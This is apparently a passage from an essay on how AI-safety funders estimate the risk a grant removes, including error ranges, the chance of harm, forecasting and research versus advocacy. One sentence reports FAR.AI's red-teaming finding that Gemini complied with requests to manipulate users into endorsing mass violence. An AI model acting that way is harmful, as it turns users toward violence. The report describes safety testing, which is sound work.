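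If the law passed, it would lower the risk from 5% to 4.95%, a reduction of 50 in 100,000. The think tank's programme makes the law only 5 percentage points more likely to pass, say from 40% to 45%, so the programme's expected reduction is 5% of 50 in 100,000, or 2.5 in 100,000. The funder should enter the 5-point increase, not the full 45% chance. Evidence that the think tank has influenced laws before makes the 5-point guess less arbitrary.

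The law might also do harm, perhaps because officials come to trust a test that misses the real danger. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it raises the risk by as much as the funder hopes to lower it. The expected benefit is then 70% of 2.5 in 100,000 minus 30% of 2.5 in 100,000, which is 1 in 100,000.

Whether that is worth $2 million depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it killed 100 million people and each of them lost 40 years of healthy life, the programme would save 40,000 healthy years on average, at $50 each. That is roughly the minimum standard in Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, which is one year of healthy life for every $50 spent. The foundation's methods are most developed for global health, so the comparison is loose, but on these figures the programme would just qualify. If the programme had no chance of doing harm, each healthy year would cost $20, and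 it would meet the standard easily.

Suppose each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The benefit would be 27 times smaller than the funder thinks if all three are too high, and 27 times larger if all three are too low. It could therefore be anywhere from about 0.04 to 27 in 100,000, a 729-fold range. A year of healthy life could cost less than $2 or as much as $1,350, so the programme might be a very good use of money or a poor one.

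Independent errors would partly cancel out. If each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the answer has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 6.7. The top of that range is about 45 times the bottom, instead of 729 times. But the errors are probably not independent. A grantmaker who likes a project may overestimate both its chance of success and the good that success would do.

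Multiplying best guesses can also understate the average benefit, because an error that triples the answer changes it by more than one that divides it by three. With the bell curve above, the average is about twice the central estimate. However, Coefficient Giving suspects that its models are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which would lower the true figure.

### When success might do harm

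Errors in those three guesses change the size of the benefit, but the chance of harm can turn it into a loss. In the example, the expected benefit reaches zero when that chance is 50%. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the expected benefit is only 0.25 in 100,000 at a 30% chance of harm and reaches zero at 33%.

Muehlhauser used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm reduces its expected benefit. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving almost nothing, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. The second has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of having no effect. Although it is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, it produces only 20 net units on average,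 at $50,000 each.

Muehlhauser met this kind of doubt more often in AI governance than in some of his foundation's other work, such as grants for technical alignment research. It was often serious enough to stop the foundation prioritising a goal. For example, he did not know whether speeding up AI development would help or hurt. It might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, since everyone could gain at once, but it would also leave less time to develop and test safeguards. In 2020 the foundation had no concrete list of intermediate goals (nearer results pursued in the hope of a better final outcome) because its views on their effects were still changing.

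Funders cannot easily tell from results how much risk a programme removes for its cost, so they have to rely on indirect signs of progress. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the choice of signs often depends on a funder's strategy. A funder who thinks careful companies make AI safer will count a careful company's growth as success, while one who fears an AI race will count the same growth as failure.

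Research that reveals whether a goal is harmful can therefore be very valuable. If a funder could learn in advance whether Muehlhauser's riskier grant would do harm, and refuse it if so, the average benefit would rise from 20 units to 40. This helps explain why his foundation paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing. It also funded training and advice for governments, and a few goals it already trusted, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems work as intended.

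### Four ways to make things worse

Preparedness work can backfire by producing rules too early. *Position* (2024) warns that badly designed rules can shield large companies from competition and burden research without making AI safer. Its examples include disclosure requirements, usually among the mildest rules proposed, so a funder should not assume that a modest proposal is harmless. Reduced competition is a harm but not a catastrophe, so the funder should record it separately and lower its estimate of risk removed only for effects such as slower safety research.

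The work can also speed up a race. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the best-known example. Campos and Schiff report critics' view that the grant helped the company succeed and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have given the foundation more say over safety. Both points are plausible, but if a grantee could easily have replaced the money, the funder deserves little credit for good results as well as little blame for bad ones.

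Even a funder that gives no money to AI companies can encourage a race. Programmes that teach officials how powerful AI may become can lead them to want to build it first, as some players did in RAND's exercise about a Chinese AI programme. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes partly because the programme offered opportunities to speed up AI, which made Lightcone seriously doubt that it had done more good than harm.

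Advocacy can make AI a partisan subject. A campaign might raise a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points if Democrats control Congress, but lower it by 15 points if Republicans do. If each party is equally likely to be in control, this campaign reduces the bill's chance by 2.5 points on average. Campaigners who work mainly with Democrats might notice only the gain. Measures that one party associates with the other can also be short-lived. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's order on AI.

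Finally, preparedness work can make people feel safer than they are. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warns that compulsory tests produce only "the appearance of safety" if regulators test for the wrong risks or cannot compare results. The same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody recorded the testing conditions. A weak test does the most damage when it changes a decision, such as when a minister who would have delayed a model approves it because it passed. The country is then worse off than with no test.

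### How funders choose in practice

Coefficient Giving is willing to fund projects that will probably fail. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as being as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it would even support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It defends this approach by citing successes such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and is credited with saving about a billion people from starvation.

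Those examples show that a few successes can make up for many failures, but the foundation picked them because they succeeded. To judge the approach, one would need to know what philanthropists spent on all the risky projects that failed. Coefficient Giving does admit to some disappointments. After Covid, for instance, it supported campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but the government never authorised most of the proposed funding. Failures like this are hard to interpret because even well-chosen grants can all fail. If 20 independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, all of them will fail about 12% of the time.

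The hits-based approach makes sense when failed projects usually have no effect. As Muehlhauser noted, a funder using it can tolerate many more such failures than harmful ones. Coefficient Giving therefore also asks how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided.

Where it can, the foundation multiplies estimates together, much as in the testing law example. One case is a $350,000 project to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, and countries with a serious lead problem would have to use it and then get lead out of the paint on sale. The foundation estimated the chance of each step and expected the project to save about 23,000 years of healthy life, at roughly $15 each. The steps resemble those for an AI law, but researchers can later measure how much lead is in the paint, while nobody will be able to check whether a law lowered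 the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4.95%.

Coefficient Giving staff call these estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations. According to the organisation's *How we use AI to speed up our work*, a staff member built a tool that uses AI to draft them from a grant idea, for a grantmaker to review. This saves time, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate if the inputs are still guesses.

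Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains its AI grants without estimating how much risk they remove. In the first half of 2026, its fund for global catastrophic risks directed over $1 million to five projects. Its main reasons were that regulators lacked the means to test AI properly, and that the institutions that use the tests might lose political support or duplicate one another's work.

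The largest grant, $500,000, went to a team at FAR.AI, a research organisation that had found that Google's Gemini would comply with requests to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. After FAR.AI reported this, Google reduced the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This measured change in a real system is unusually good evidence for this field, though it concerns one company's model and one kind of misuse. A $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience funded polling and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, on the grounds that defending the institute costs far less than rebuilding it. The comparison is sensible, but it justifies the grant only if the institute is in real danger and the campaign can help save it. Founders Pledge could have made the case easier to check by stating how likely it thought each condition was.

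### A week's attempt to rank charities

GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, tries to fund programmes that do several times as much good per dollar as cash transfers to poor people. It may, for example, require at least ten times as much. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes one person's attempt to apply this kind of evaluation to AI safety, spending about 20 hours over a week.

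The author sorted more than 50 organisations by theory of change because there were too many to evaluate one by one. Some work on "guarding", such as tests and laws meant to stop companies from building or releasing unsafe AI. Others work on "robustness", meaning techniques that make the AI safer. The author then focused on non-profits that work on the robustness of superintelligent systems and found 13. Six of these were publicly asking for donations, but the author was "pretty unsure" how to rank those six.

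Twenty hours is far too little to show that a ranking is impossible, and the author expected to reach quite different conclusions after 100. The attempt is more useful for showing what information small donors lack. Often they have only an organisation's own appeal for money and the knowledge that larger funders have not supported it. They may take that lack of support as a sign that the project is bad, although it may never have applied. The author asked the large funders to publish more of their reasoning, and suggested that experts leave quick anonymous reactions, such as "Right idea, wrong team" or that a project speeds up AI at least as much as it makes AI safer. The second reaction would warn donors about possible harm as well as failure.

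### Forecasting who will use the work

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* forecasts something easier to observe than a reduction in risk. The company's AI forecaster estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly public action based on an organisation's new work. It did this for 18 organisations at three donation sizes each, and the 54 estimates cost $57 in total.

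The forecaster has to separate the effect of a donation from what the donation reveals about the project. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a version of the study for donors, explains that people tend to fund projects they expect to succeed. A forecaster who hears that a project has full funding may therefore raise their estimate of its chances because funders seem confident in it, rather than because the money will help. To avoid this, FutureSearch asked what would happen with and without the donation, allowing for other funders who might step in.

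The last column of this table divides the full donation by the increase in the chance of success:

| Organisation | Outcome | Full donation | Chance without it | Chance with it | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Two of its outputs adopted by recognised safety organisations | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Token taxes | Policy memo cited in an official document or proceeding | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | $18,000 |
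| ControlAI | Support from 250 legislators in G7 countries outside the US or in the European Parliament | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Journalism cited in two official proceedings | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| Forethought | Research used as a basis for action in two official documents | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | $322,000 |

Tarbell is the most likely to succeed, but a donation would barely change its chances. Full funding would raise ControlAI's chances the most, and AI Safety Camp's chances would rise the most per dollar. A donor might also give less than the full amount, since the first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance of success by 15 percentage points and the next $750,000 adds only 16.

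These figures do not show which donation would do the most good, because FutureSearch chose a different outcome for each organisation, and a camp participant's paper is easier to adopt than a government policy. Work can also be used without helping. A forecast that 250 legislators will support a campaign does not show whether the campaign's aims would reduce risk.

FutureSearch also asked a Claude agent to forecast three of the cases. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how a model was trained, FutureSearch gave an 11% chance of success without a donation and Claude gave 28%. Claude had found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising the EU, which FutureSearch had missed. This 17-point gap was larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected a $2.47 million donation to add. But Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters without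 questioning it. FutureSearch says its forecaster outperforms leading general-purpose agents, but it sells the tool, and these forecasts will not resolve until the end of 2028.

### Should funders pay for research or advocacy?

Critics accuse the large AI safety funders of having no formal criteria and of preferring research to advocacy. Some of these critics ran advocacy groups that the funders turned down. One of them directed the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed for lack of money. He said he did not know "what criteria or measurement system they're using".

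The critics want funders to award points for stated achievements, publish the scoring system and explain in writing any decision to overrule a score. Otherwise, they argue, grantmakers who trained as researchers will favour the kind of work they know. The critics count at least three people researching American AI policy for every person advocating for it, and say that good proposals go unused because nobody presents them to legislators. They add that 11 large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies lobby on many subjects and other groups also lobby for AI safety, but the gap is still clearly large.

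At least one funder has published criteria, so the charge that there are none is too strong. In its call for AI governance projects, Open Philanthropy listed six: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. But the foundation weighed them "holistically" and told most first-stage applicants not to expect feedback, so an applicant could know the criteria without knowing how much each one mattered. To judge cost-effectiveness, it asked whether the budget was reasonable for the planned activities, which is much easier to answer than how much risk the project would remove per dollar.

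Grantmakers reply that estimates of how much risk a programme removes are too unreliable to decide grants, and that applicants would tailor their work to whatever earned points. If a funder rewarded meetings with legislators, for example, groups could arrange hundreds of useless ones. A rejection may also be weak evidence about quality, because the funder may lack staff time or think another donor more suitable. Published scores would still help if the funder treated them as a check on its judgement. Coefficient Giving says that its investigators forecast the odds of success and track the results. It could publish how often those forecasts come true without revealing anything about individual applicants.

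There are better arguments for preferring research. A failed study usually just wastes money, while a failed campaign can entrench a bad law or turn a political party against the subject. American tax law also limits how much lobbying a charity can do, and donors cannot deduct gifts to groups that lobby without those limits. These rules explain part of the imbalance, but they are not evidence that research does more good. Individual donors can more easily support lobbying, so they may find better opportunities there than a foundation can.

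The choice depends heavily on how likely the proposal is to do harm. In the testing law example, suppose the funder can spend another $2 million either on doubling the campaign's effect or on research that reveals, before the campaign starts, whether the law would help. If the research shows that the law would do harm, the funder drops the campaign.

| Chance that the law does harm | Risk removed by the original campaign | With twice the advocacy | With research first |
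|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 in 100,000 | 4.0 in 100,000 | 2.3 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 1.0 in 100,000 | 2.0 in 100,000 | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| 45% | 0.3 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |

Advocacy is better than research only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Real research is seldom so conclusive, which favours advocacy. Delay favours it too, because a three-year study can't inform a vote that Congress will hold on a bill this spring. The critics are therefore most persuasive about proposals that experts have already examined closely, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They are less persuasive about whether to speed up or slow down AI as a whole, because people who have studied that question for years still disagree.

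### When to use the number

A funder can use an estimate of risk removed to reject a bad proposal even when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose an organisation wants $20 million for a series of conferences that would raise the chance of the testing law passing by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if the funder tripled its other two guesses, to a 15% risk of catastrophe and a law that removes 3% of that risk, and ignored any chance of harm, a year of healthy life would still cost over $1,100, about 22 times the $50 limit.

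Numbers also help when two projects share the same unknowns. If two think tanks want to promote the same law for the same price, the funder only has to judge which is more likely to get it passed. It does not need to know the risk of catastrophe or how well the law would work, since both affect the two projects equally.

A ranking is safer when the projects differ more but reviewers can still agree on which is better. To test a ranking, the funder can repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. If one project ranks above another in 90% of the runs, the funder can put it first without claiming to know how much risk it removes. If it ranks higher in only 55%, the two are effectively tied, and the funder might choose the one whose results it can check sooner.

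When the main doubt is whether a project would do harm, a robust option may be better than the one with the highest estimate. The original campaign removes 1 in 100,000 with a 30% chance of harm, while a project to train emergency staff removes 0.8 in 100,000 with a 5% chance. If both chances of harm are really ten percentage points higher, the campaign's benefit falls to 0.5 in 100,000 and the training project's only to about 0.6. A funder who cannot tell whether the campaign's chance of harm is 30% or 40% should therefore fund the training.
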